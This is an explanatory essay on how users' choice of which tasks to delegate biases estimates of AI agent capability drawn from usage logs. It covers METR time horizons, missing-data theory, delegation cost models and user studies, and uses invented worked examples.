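# Inferring AI agent capability from usage logs when users choose what to delegate

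## What usage logs leave out

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task over several steps. Companies that run agents keep usage logs, which record the tasks users gave an agent and what happened to them. Because these logs cover a lot of real work, people use them to estimate an agent's capability, which is the share of a stated set of tasks that the agent would complete, with stated tools and human help, if users gave it all of them. The easiest figure to get is the observed success rate, the share of delegated tasks that the log records as successful. But this rate covers a filtered set of tasks, because users mostly delegate what they expect the agent to do well. They do the other tasks themselves or leave them undone, so the logs don't show how the agent would have done on them.

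Anthropic (2026) quantified the difference in a January report on the use of its Claude models. Its researchers sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat application, and one million records from its API, which other firms' software uses to call the models. Both samples came from one week in November 2025, when most of the traffic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of it was chat rather than agent work in the strict sense, but users chose what to bring in either case. For each transcript, Claude estimated how long a person would need to do the task alone and judged, with some errors, whether the task had succeeded. The researchers averaged these figures within each entry of O*NET, the standard US catalogue of occupational tasks, plotted success against human time, and fitted a straight line.

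The point where that line crosses 50% is modeled on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is estimated. The staff use over a hundred automatically scored software tasks and pay skilled contractors to do most of them while being timed. They run the agent six times on each task and fit a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Sonnet 4.5 crossed 50% at about 2 hours on those tasks, at 3.5 hours in Anthropic's API records, and at about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

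The 19-hour figure is a fragile extrapolation. The average Claude.ai task would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of tasks succeeded. A line from there to 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour, so an error of three points in the line's height would move the point where it crosses 50% by roughly three hours. This arithmetic is rough because the fitted line runs through averages for kinds of task, not through single conversations. It is safer to conclude only that the Claude.ai horizon was several times METR's.

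### Why one model had three horizons

Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that Claude's users choose their tasks, whereas METR assigns a fixed set. Users consider what is likely to work, how much effort the problem takes to set up and how much time a success would save. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate in the logs overstates the rate across all the tasks they might have brought. Anthropic calls this "a form of selection bias" in a shorter summary. The second reason is that a Claude.ai user can split a long task into steps, check each result and correct the course, so a logged success on a ten-hour task may be a dozen successes on shorter tasks, with a person guiding Claude between them.

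The API records leave little room for users' steering to have affected the results. Nothing linked a request to earlier ones, so Anthropic could analyse each only as a single exchange, sometimes one from the middle of a longer session. The overall success rate was 49%, compared with 67% on Claude.ai. Splitting sessions this way may distort the rate in either direction, because a finished step can be counted as a finished task, and an exchange that was never meant to finish anything can be counted as a failure. But it largely rules out users' corrections as the reason the API horizon was longer than METR's, which leaves either the choice of tasks or the way the horizon was measured.

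Users' choice of tasks could greatly raise the success rate in a log. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded at every attempt on around a third of the tasks, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore predicts success on average, but tasks of equal length differ enormously in how reliably the model completes them. A user who could tell these groups apart and delegated only the reliable third would produce a log with 100% success at a length where the fixed test gives about half. No user can predict success that well, but even partial foresight would raise the success rate, and in a log this looks the same as a longer horizon.

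Differences in how human times were measured could also explain much of the gap. Claude estimated the times in Anthropic's data, while METR timed contractors who were new to each task and probably took longer than an expert familiar with the project would. METR's own times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recomputed the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The API horizon exceeded METR's by a factor of 1.75, so differences in method could explain that whole gap without any selection effect. They are unlikely to explain the nearly tenfold gap for Claude.ai.

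The two-hour figure is old. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. In June METR (2026) ran a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update shows continued exponential gains in some capabilities and weaker performance where the work calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about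 a working week. Usage logs are therefore more tempting than they were a year ago, because test builders are running short of long, hard tasks and users have plenty of them.

By late 2026, the reverse gap had also appeared, with tests implying longer horizons than logs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons from internal use at OpenAI and Google with those implied by benchmark scores for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's own figures for October point the same way. Its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

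The comparison doesn't support Naam's conclusion that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about current capability. The benchmark horizon was converted from a general index of model scores, not measured directly. The company figure counts success on research work, which is messier than a test suite with automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The comparison also doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Under selection on belief, users delegate tasks based on whether they expect the agent to succeed. If those expectations are at all accurate, this raises the logged success rate above the rate for all the tasks those users had. It doesn't determine how the logged rate compares with the rate on a test that someone else built from other tasks.

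### Success at what, and with whose help

Much of the disagreement over such numbers arises because people use one name for different quantities. Usage logs give the most direct evidence about the agent's success rate on delegated tasks. A manager who wants to know how often staff will have to redo the agent's work needs only this rate. Users' choice of what to delegate doesn't bias the estimate, because the manager is asking only about the tasks they delegate, but this holds only while they keep choosing tasks in the same way.

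A firm considering sending all its work to an agent needs to know how well the agent does on every task, including those nobody has yet risked delegating. The direct way to find out is to try agents on the firm's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar test at the research organisation Epoch AI. Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

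More often, the firm just wants people to use the agent somewhat more than they do now. It then needs to know the agent's marginal success rate, meaning its success rate on the next tasks users would delegate if the price fell, they took a training course or management encouraged them. Users have held these tasks back so far, perhaps with good reason, so the average success rate on tasks they already delegate may be a poor guide.

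METR's time horizon summarises an agent's success on a fixed test set. It can be used to compare one agent with another, or this year's agents with last year's, because every agent faces the same tasks. Its usefulness for a particular workplace depends on how closely the test resembles the work there.

Each of these quantities has at least two versions, with and without human help, and they can differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of agent use among the company's researchers, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes on these tasks therefore gives less than half the success rate of counting them all. Even the lower rate may understate how often the agent would succeed alone, because a person may interrupt an attempt that would have recovered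 without help.

A study can also measure what a person and an agent achieve together, so that the person's help is part of the result. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A usage log cannot hold the task constant in this way, because users who get a better model may bring it different tasks.

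An agent's "true capability" has no value until somebody specifies the set of tasks and the help the agent gets. In OpenAI's internal data, one population of agents had an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for its users), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At those rates, a team whose work is 90% monitoring and 10% serving code would see 74% success, and a team with the opposite mix would see 30%. Each figure would be correct for that team's mix of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its own test suite, it likewise saw the importance of defining the distribution of tasks over which it wants to measure performance.

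One reasonable objection is that psychometricians treat ability as a property of the test-taker and difficulty as a property of the question. In the simplest form of item response theory, the family of models behind many standardised exams, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, and a stays the same whatever the items are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied models of this family to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly the same across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily with task length outside that range. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

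A single ability score can thus summarise a test suite well, but to convert it into a success rate, one must specify the tasks and their difficulty. Using a single score also means assuming that all agents find roughly the same tasks hard. When an agent's results are as uneven as 79% and 25%, a score from one suite may not apply to another.

### Why the remaining outcomes are missing

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the log of an agent's run into three parts. The inputs are the instructions, the available tools and any standing prompt from the provider. The execution is a loop in which the model produces text, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, sometimes for thousands of steps. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Unlike the benchmark logs they discuss, a usage log has no built-in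 grader, so someone must infer whether the agent succeeded from the transcript, the user's reaction or what became of the work. It also has no list of tasks drawn up beforehand. Researchers can use such a list to find runs missing from a benchmark log, but a usage log has no record of the tasks users kept for themselves.

A success rate computed from logs also depends on who uses the agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied logs of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and separated people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. Adoption is nearly universal among the staff and patchy elsewhere, so a success rate pooled across the three groups would give the most weight to the heaviest users.

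Studying the tasks users keep requires a list of all tasks from a source other than the logs, such as a firm's ticket tracker. For each task on such a list, let D be 1 if the user delegated it and 0 if the user kept it. Let Y be 1 if the agent would complete the task with the stated tools and help, and 0 if it would fail. Y is defined for kept tasks too, though nobody observes it. Let X be the task's recorded features, such as its category or estimated length, and let B be the user's belief about whether the agent will succeed. Logs rarely contain B.

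The observed success rate is P(Y = 1 | D = 1), the probability of success among delegated tasks. Capability on the whole list is P(Y = 1), and the two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

Let D = 1 if a user delegates a task to the agent, and Y = 1 if the agent would succeed at the task if given it. The agent's success rate across all tasks is then P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0). Usage logs that record only delegated tasks can be used to estimate P(Y = 1 | D = 1), but they leave out the share of tasks users kept, P(D = 0), and the agent's success rate on those tasks, P(Y = 1 | D = 0).

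The log and the task list between them supply everything on the right except the last factor, the success rate on kept tasks. Rearranging gives the error that comes from reading the observed rate as capability:

observed rate − capability = P(D = 0) × [P(Y = 1 | D = 1) − P(Y = 1 | D = 0)].

The error in estimating an agent's capability from usage logs is small if users delegate nearly everything, or if the agent would do about as well on the tasks users keep for themselves as on the ones they delegate. It is large when users keep many tasks and correctly judge which ones the agent would do badly.

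Whether a correction can work depends on why the outcomes are missing, which statisticians describe in terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Outcomes are missing completely at random if delegation is unrelated to the task, so P(D = 1) is the same for all values of Y, X and B. This happens, for example, when a firm sends every third ticket to the agent by ticket number. The delegated tickets are then a random sample, and the observed success rate equals capability on the full list, apart from chance variation.

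Outcomes are missing at random, a confusing name, if whether an outcome is missing depends only on recorded facts. In symbols, P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X). Imagine a routing program that reads the category on each ticket and sends the agent 90% of the documentation tickets and 20% of the database migrations, picking by lot within each category. The overall success rate is now misleading, because easy categories crowd the log. Within a category, though, the delegated tickets are still a random sample, so an analyst can estimate success for each category and put the categories back together in their true proportions. (This requires that users delegate every kind of task at least sometimes.)

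Outcomes are missing not at random if whether an outcome is missing still depends on the outcome itself after accounting for all recorded facts. For example, a developer might open a ticket labelled "bug", recognise a fault caused by an undocumented quirk of an old server, doubt that the agent will find it, and fix it by hand. The next ticket has the same label but looks simple, so the developer delegates it. The developer cannot see the outcome (Y) in advance, but the decision to delegate (D) depends on the developer's belief about whether the agent will succeed (B), and that belief carries information about Y that the recorded facts (X) lack.

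Both parts of that last condition must hold. If users followed their hunches but the hunches added nothing to what the category already predicted about outcomes, outcomes would still be missing at random. The classification also depends on what the log records. If the developer's tool had asked for a guess at the agent's chances before each ticket and stored the answers for kept tickets too, B would have been part of X, and outcomes would be missing at random even with the same user behaviour.

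### An example log

In an invented workplace, we can know the agent's true success rate. This one has 1,000 tasks, 600 routine and 400 hard, and its ticket tracker lists every task with that label. The agent has the same tools and the same human help on every task, and we assume for now that every recorded outcome is correct. Users judge whether each task looks promising before deciding whether to delegate it. They find 400 of the routine tasks promising, and the agent would succeed on 90% of those and 60% of the other 200. They find 100 of the hard tasks promising, and the agent would succeed on 70% of those and 20% of the other 300. Users delegate 80% of the promising tasks and 10% of the rest. Neither the usage log nor the tracker records which tasks looked promising.

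| Kind of task | Looks promising | Tasks | Agent would complete | Delegated | Completed in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | yes | 400 | 360 | 320 | 288 |
| Routine | no | 200 | 120 | 20 | 12 |
| Hard | yes | 100 | 70 | 80 | 56 |
| Hard | no | 300 | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| All | | 1,000 | 610 | 450 | 362 |

An analyst with the log and the tracker knows only part of what is in this table, namely that there were 600 routine and 400 hard tasks, that users delegated 340 and 110 of them, respectively, and that the agent completed 300 and 62 of those. The observed success rate is 362 out of 450, or 80.4%. The table also shows that the agent would have completed 248 of the 550 tasks users kept, or 45.1%, so its capability on the full list is 610 out of 1,000, or 61%. The formula for the error gives 0.55 × (80.4 − 45.1), or 19.4 percentage points.

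The other target quantities differ in the same workplace. The agent would score 56% on a fixed test set with equal numbers of typical routine tasks and typical hard tasks. Its success rate on the next tasks users would delegate depends on why they delegate them. If a reminder leads users to hand over promising tasks they had kept out of habit, the agent will complete 86% of them, which is above the log's average. If management orders users to delegate tasks they don't trust the agent to do, it will complete 36%.

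The outcomes here are missing not at random, because even among tasks of similar difficulty, users were more likely to delegate the ones that the agent would complete. They delegated 62.5% of the routine tasks that the agent would complete and 33% of those it would fail. For hard tasks, the shares were 48% and 18%. If the logs also recorded users' impressions of each task, controlling for them would remove this dependence, since users delegated 80% of the routine tasks that looked promising, whether or not the agent would succeed.

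The analyst cannot tell from the log how the agent would have done on the routine tasks users kept. The agent succeeded on 88% of the routine tasks users delegated and would have succeeded on 69% of those they kept. In another workplace, it might have succeeded on 88% of the kept tasks too, with users keeping them for reasons unrelated to its chances of success. The log from that workplace could have exactly the same 450 rows.

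## Find out how users choose tasks

Since the log can't show why users kept a task, an analyst has to ask them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about when they choose to work without one. 59% said when it would be faster or easier to do the task themselves, 51% when they want to understand the problem or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform and discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. But the answers suggest that many users compare the time and effort of delegating a task with those of doing it themselves, and that the agent's chance of success is only one part of the comparison.

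### When delegating pays

Suppose a task would cost the user h hours by hand. Delegating it costs k hours for setting up the agent and checking the result, whether or not the agent succeeds. The user believes the agent will succeed with probability p, notices every failure, and then does the task by hand from the beginning. Delegating therefore costs k + (1 − p)h on average, and keeping the task costs h. Delegating is cheaper when

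k + (1 − p)h < h, or p > k/h.

A 10-minute task with 5 minutes of overhead is worth delegating only if the agent has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. For a 10-hour task with 1 hour of overhead, a 10% chance is enough, because one success saves as much time as the user spends on overhead in ten attempts.

The same rule follows from a more general model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, if one assumes that checking catches every error. In their model, workers also decide how carefully to check, and they miss some errors. Let φ be the share of failures the user notices, and L the cost to the user of one that slips through. The threshold becomes

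p > 1 − (h − k) / (φh + (1 − φ)L).

For the 10-hour task, a user who notices 80% of failures and would lose 40 hours to each one they miss needs the agent to have a 44% chance of success, instead of 10%, for delegating to be worthwhile. If somebody else bears that loss, L is zero for the user, and delegating is worthwhile for them even when the agent is certain to fail. Huang and colleagues show how workers who respond sensibly to their own incentives can delegate too much from their employer's point of view.

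Users seem to treat high stakes as a reason to keep a task. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study of experienced developers, eight respondents called agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks and none called them suitable. For complex tasks, 16 called them unsuitable and three called them suitable. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students tried a general-purpose agent on five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom when it was advising them or when little was at stake, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to other people. Keeping high-stakes tasks biases the success rate in a log only if the agent would do better or worse on them than on other tasks. If high-stakes tasks also tend to be harder for the agent, the logged rate will be too high, even though users weren't trying to predict success.

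### Why selection changes the curve as well as its level

The threshold k/h usually differs between short and long tasks, so selection can distort the relationship between success and task length. Suppose an agent's success rate doesn't depend on task length. At every length, it has a 90% chance of completing each task in one third of the tasks, 45% in another third and 15% in the rest, so it would complete 50% overall. Users know which group each task belongs to and follow the simple rule. They delegate 10-minute tasks only from the 90% group, but they delegate all the 10-hour tasks. The log then shows success falling from 90% to 50% as tasks get longer, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent is worse at long tasks.

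This depends on overhead growing more slowly than the task. If overhead is always a tenth of the task, the threshold is 10% at every length and this distortion disappears. If overhead grows faster than the task, users will be choosier about long tasks, and success in the log will fall more slowly with length than the agent's ability does. Reviewing an agent's code may work this way, since 55% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said large changes, or changes to many files, were difficult to review. Such choosiness might also help explain why success in Anthropic's Claude.ai data fell by only about one percentage point per hour of task length. An analyst can check how overhead grows by measuring the time users spend on instructions and review for a sample of short and long tasks.

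People don't follow the rule exactly, partly because they misjudge how much time delegating saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants on 24 simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. People predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. The easier versions took them 70.2 seconds with the chatbot and 60.2 without. Since k was greater than h, using the chatbot on these versions wasn't worthwhile even if it always succeeded, yet participants given the choice used it 38% of the time.

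Participants who had to use the chatbot on two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for participants who had started by working alone. Habits like this weaken selection on short tasks, because users delegate many tasks that they would do themselves under the rule. These tasks took a few minutes, though, and users may think harder before setting up an agent for an afternoon's work.

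### How well beliefs predict success

Selection on belief biases a log only as far as users' beliefs predict outcomes. This is easiest to see within one category of task. Let q be the share of tasks that users find promising, a the difference between their delegation rates for promising and other tasks, and b the difference between the agent's success rates on them. If nothing else links delegation to success, then

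observed rate − capability = q(1 − q) × a × b / (share of tasks delegated).

For routine tasks in the example log, this gives 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.567, or 8.2 percentage points. The error is larger for hard tasks, at 23.9 points, because users' impressions separate successes from failures better there and users delegate a smaller share. Either error would be zero if users delegated both groups equally often (a = 0) or if the agent did equally well on both (b = 0).

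When judging a log, it matters more whether users can tell which tasks the agent is likelier to complete than whether their average forecast is right. A user who predicts 95% success on tasks where the agent manages 70%, and 75% on tasks where it manages 40%, is overconfident about both but ranks them correctly, and so can still create a large bias. A user who predicts 55% for every task may be right on average, but can't use that belief to choose between tasks.

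It is well established that users' beliefs affect what they delegate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people 30 trials each, divided between checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on images. Before each trial, participants stated how likely the AI was to be correct. They then chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Raising this belief from 40% to 80% roughly doubled the odds that they would let the AI answer. When the researchers controlled for this belief, participants' confidence in their own ability lowered those odds.

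The participants' beliefs were less accurate than they could have been. When people moved to a new kind of task, each additional 10 points in their final estimate of the AI's accuracy on the previous kind raised their starting estimate by 3 to 4 points, even though the tasks had little in common. Within a task, they adjusted to successes and failures about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Both habits make users slower to learn where the AI does well, and they have more to relearn with every new model. But participants estimated the AI's accuracy on a kind of task, so the experiment didn't measure how well they could pick out the individual questions it would get right.

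People often use their own sense of difficulty as a guide when choosing tasks. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) measured how many people got each of 414 problems from a standard school mathematics test wrong. ChatGPT 3.5's success on the same problems had no correlation with human difficulty, but participants expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder. For every extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by 0.32 points, about half as much as they did when forecasting for another person.

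In a further experiment, participants made 60 choices between the AI and a human, and saw after each one whether the chosen solver had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, whereas humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box. These participants delegated badly, but a log of their choices would still have given an accurate estimate of the AI's success rate, because that rate was the same for both sets.

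That result depended on the model. Tasks that take people longer are harder for current agents on average, so a user who relies on human difficulty will often be right. Fithian's analysis suggests an exception for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which were all about equally difficult for AI systems. Within that range, a user who does the longer tasks themselves may be filtering the log by task length even though it barely predicts success.

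In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to AI errors that don't track how hard a task is for humans. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. They could use it only if their bid matched or beat a random price, which they paid instead of their bid. This gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

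The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. As a share of the reward, bids fell from 54% to 42%, while the success rate participants had seen fell from 90% to 50%. Part of the gap between bids and success rates may reflect caution, or participants' doubts about their own ability to write the prompts. Failures on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. This is some evidence that people don't penalize AI more for failing at easy things, although easy failures did lower participants' expectations more in a separate questionnaire. These experiments suggest that ordinary users have some foresight but not much. Professionals who use one agent every day on the same codebase may well have more, but nobody seems to have measured it directly.

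Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates how much users' choices could affect what a log shows. He compares an AI's abilities to a bridge with as many 2-metre spans as 8-metre ones, where only the short spans are safe. A user who can't see the pylons must either walk the whole bridge or stay off it. A log of the whole walk would describe the bridge fairly, with 80% of the distance on dangerous spans. A user who can see the pylons will cross only the short spans, and a log of those crossings would make the bridge look safe. Gans also argues that when tasks differ in many ways, users are slow to learn where a model is reliable. If he is right, users should get better at choosing suitable tasks as they gain experience, and a log could show improvement even if the agent hasn't changed.

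### When users keep their best tasks out of an experiment

METR has run two randomised experiments on how AI affects the time developers need, and selection made the more recent one hard to interpret. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

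The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones, even though they were wrong about the direction of AI's average effect. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. These correlations don't show whether the developers could predict which tasks AI would help with most, which is the kind of foresight that biases a usage log.

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals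 include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long tasks took.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because some developers held back tasks or declined to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks before the draw because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to join, partly because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work and partly, METR suspects, because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if the draw forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it difficult to say how long any one task had taken.

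These developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If they were even partly right, the remaining tasks understate AI's benefit, and METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. In a workplace with a usage log, the same people would give those tasks to the agent and do the less promising ones themselves, so the log would contain the tasks missing from the experiment. The preference for using AI where it seems most useful therefore makes the measured benefit too small in the experiment and usually makes the success rate too high in a log.

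The most useful tasks to delegate aren't always the ones the agent is most likely to complete. Under the simple rule, a user can expect to save ph − k hours by delegating a task, where p is the agent's chance of success, h is the hours the task would take the user, and k is the hours of overhead. A 10-hour task with a 30% chance of success and an hour of overhead saves 2 hours on average. A 10-minute task with a 95% chance and 5 minutes of overhead saves 4.5 minutes. A user with time to set up only one of them would do better to pick the long task, even though the agent will probably fail, and a log full of such choices could understate the agent's capability.

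*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's data to check whether predicted time savings came true. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% elsewhere. This is consistent with developers having some idea of where AI helps.

The evidence is weak, however, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others in search of a large difference, and it gave no measure of uncertainty. Only tasks that take over an hour by hand can save an hour, so the result may also reflect task length. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped the missing half about as much as it helped the top of the observed sample, which gave a speedup of 20%. That figure illustrates how much selection might matter, but it isn't a corrected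 estimate. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and nobody knows what share of tasks they withheld.

Easy access to AI also leads users to take on new tasks. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them 3 times as fast, but median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. METR had expected a gap like this because people use AI for jobs that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard. Epoch AI likewise treats its own estimates of the time engineers save with Codex as an upper bound, because without AI they would have built less or built something else. The list of target tasks for a capability estimate therefore shouldn't come from the log, because the agent would get credit for easy work that users invented because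 they had an agent.

### When a log understates capability

The opposite bias appears when users turn to an agent because they are stuck. If someone has spent a day on a bug and has no idea how to fix it, h is very large, so almost any chance of success justifies delegating. Users fix the easy bugs themselves and don't delegate them. The log then contains the tasks that users could not solve, and the agent may well do worse on these than on the rest.

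Some evidence supports this pattern. Yu and colleagues found that participants used the chatbot on 57% of the harder versions of their tasks and 38% of the easier ones. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even when the advice was less accurate. Biswas and colleagues found that people delegate more when they doubt their own ability, so a beginner's log and an expert's log may contain quite different tasks from the same project.

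The rows below show how much this matters in the example workplace. In each one, users delegate 450 of the 1,000 tasks and the agent's capability is 61%.

| How users choose | Routine tasks delegated | Hard tasks delegated | Expected success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of promising tasks, 10% of others | 340 | 110 | 80.4% |
| By lot within each label | 340 | 110 | 68.4% |
| By lot among all tasks | 270 | 180 | 61.0% |
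| 10% of promising tasks, 80% of others | 200 | 250 | 41.6% |

When users delegate mostly unpromising tasks, the agent looks 19.4 points worse than it is, an error exactly as large as the original one but in the opposite direction. An analyst who assumed that logs always overstate an agent's capability would lower the estimate further, making it less accurate. The number of hard tasks in the log gives a clue here, since users have delegated 63% of the hard tasks and only a third of the routine ones. But users could also choose the less promising tasks within each label, and the numbers delegated wouldn't show this.

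Users' choice of tasks can also distort comparisons between models. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers said they match the model to the difficulty of the task. If they send hard tasks to a strong model, which completes 70% of them, and routine tasks to a weaker model, which completes 85%, the weaker model will look more capable in the log. Comparisons between ways of using AI have the same problem. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that workers reported saving time on 53% of tasks where AI does most or all of the work, and on 37% where it does only part. Letting AI do more may save time, but Epoch AI points out that workers may also be handing over entire tasks where AI does particularly well.

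### Record the forecast before the choice

The most useful step for a firm is to ask users how likely they think the agent is to complete each task. Users should answer on a scale from 0 to 100 just before they decide whether to delegate, and the firm should store the answers even for tasks they keep for themselves. The question should state what counts as completing the task and how much help the agent will get. Answers given after the result are much less useful, because people may remember having expected whatever happened. It also helps to record how long the user thinks the task would take by hand, how long set-up and checking would take, how much harm a missed error would do, and whether the user has already tried and failed. These factors also affect the decision, and they take a few seconds to enter.

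With these records, outcomes are missing at random if users with the same forecast and recorded facts are equally likely to delegate a task whether or not the agent would complete it. The forecasts don't have to be accurate, because if users keep a task because of a mistaken hunch, recording the hunch is enough to account for the choice.

The condition fails if users act on something they didn't report. A developer might enter a forecast of 60% for two tickets, then keep one of them because it touches the payment system. If the agent tends to fail on payment code and the firm recorded neither the stakes nor the part of the code, whether an outcome is missing still depends on whether the agent would have succeeded. The condition also fails if the developer looks at the ticket for another ten minutes after answering and changes their mind. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers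 explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. The firm should therefore record who made each choice, because a forecast of 60% may lead one person to delegate and another to keep the task.

Even a perfect record of users' beliefs is of limited use without overlap, meaning that users delegate every kind of task at least sometimes. If users strictly follow the delegation rule, they never delegate a 10-minute task with 5 minutes of overhead when they think the agent has a 30% chance of success. The log will then contain no outcomes for such tasks, and success on 10-hour tasks with the same forecast may be a poor guide to how the agent would do on them. Lapses and habits that look like noise help because they put a few unpromising tasks into the log.

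Asking the question may also change what users do, since someone who has just typed 80% may feel obliged to delegate. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues had one group of people predict their AI use and another group make the actual choices. A firm needs both the prediction and the choice from the same person, but it can ask the question for a random half of the tasks and compare delegation rates with the other half. It could also adapt the bidding method that Anthis and colleagues used, in which a careless answer costs money, though few workplaces would accept this for every ticket.

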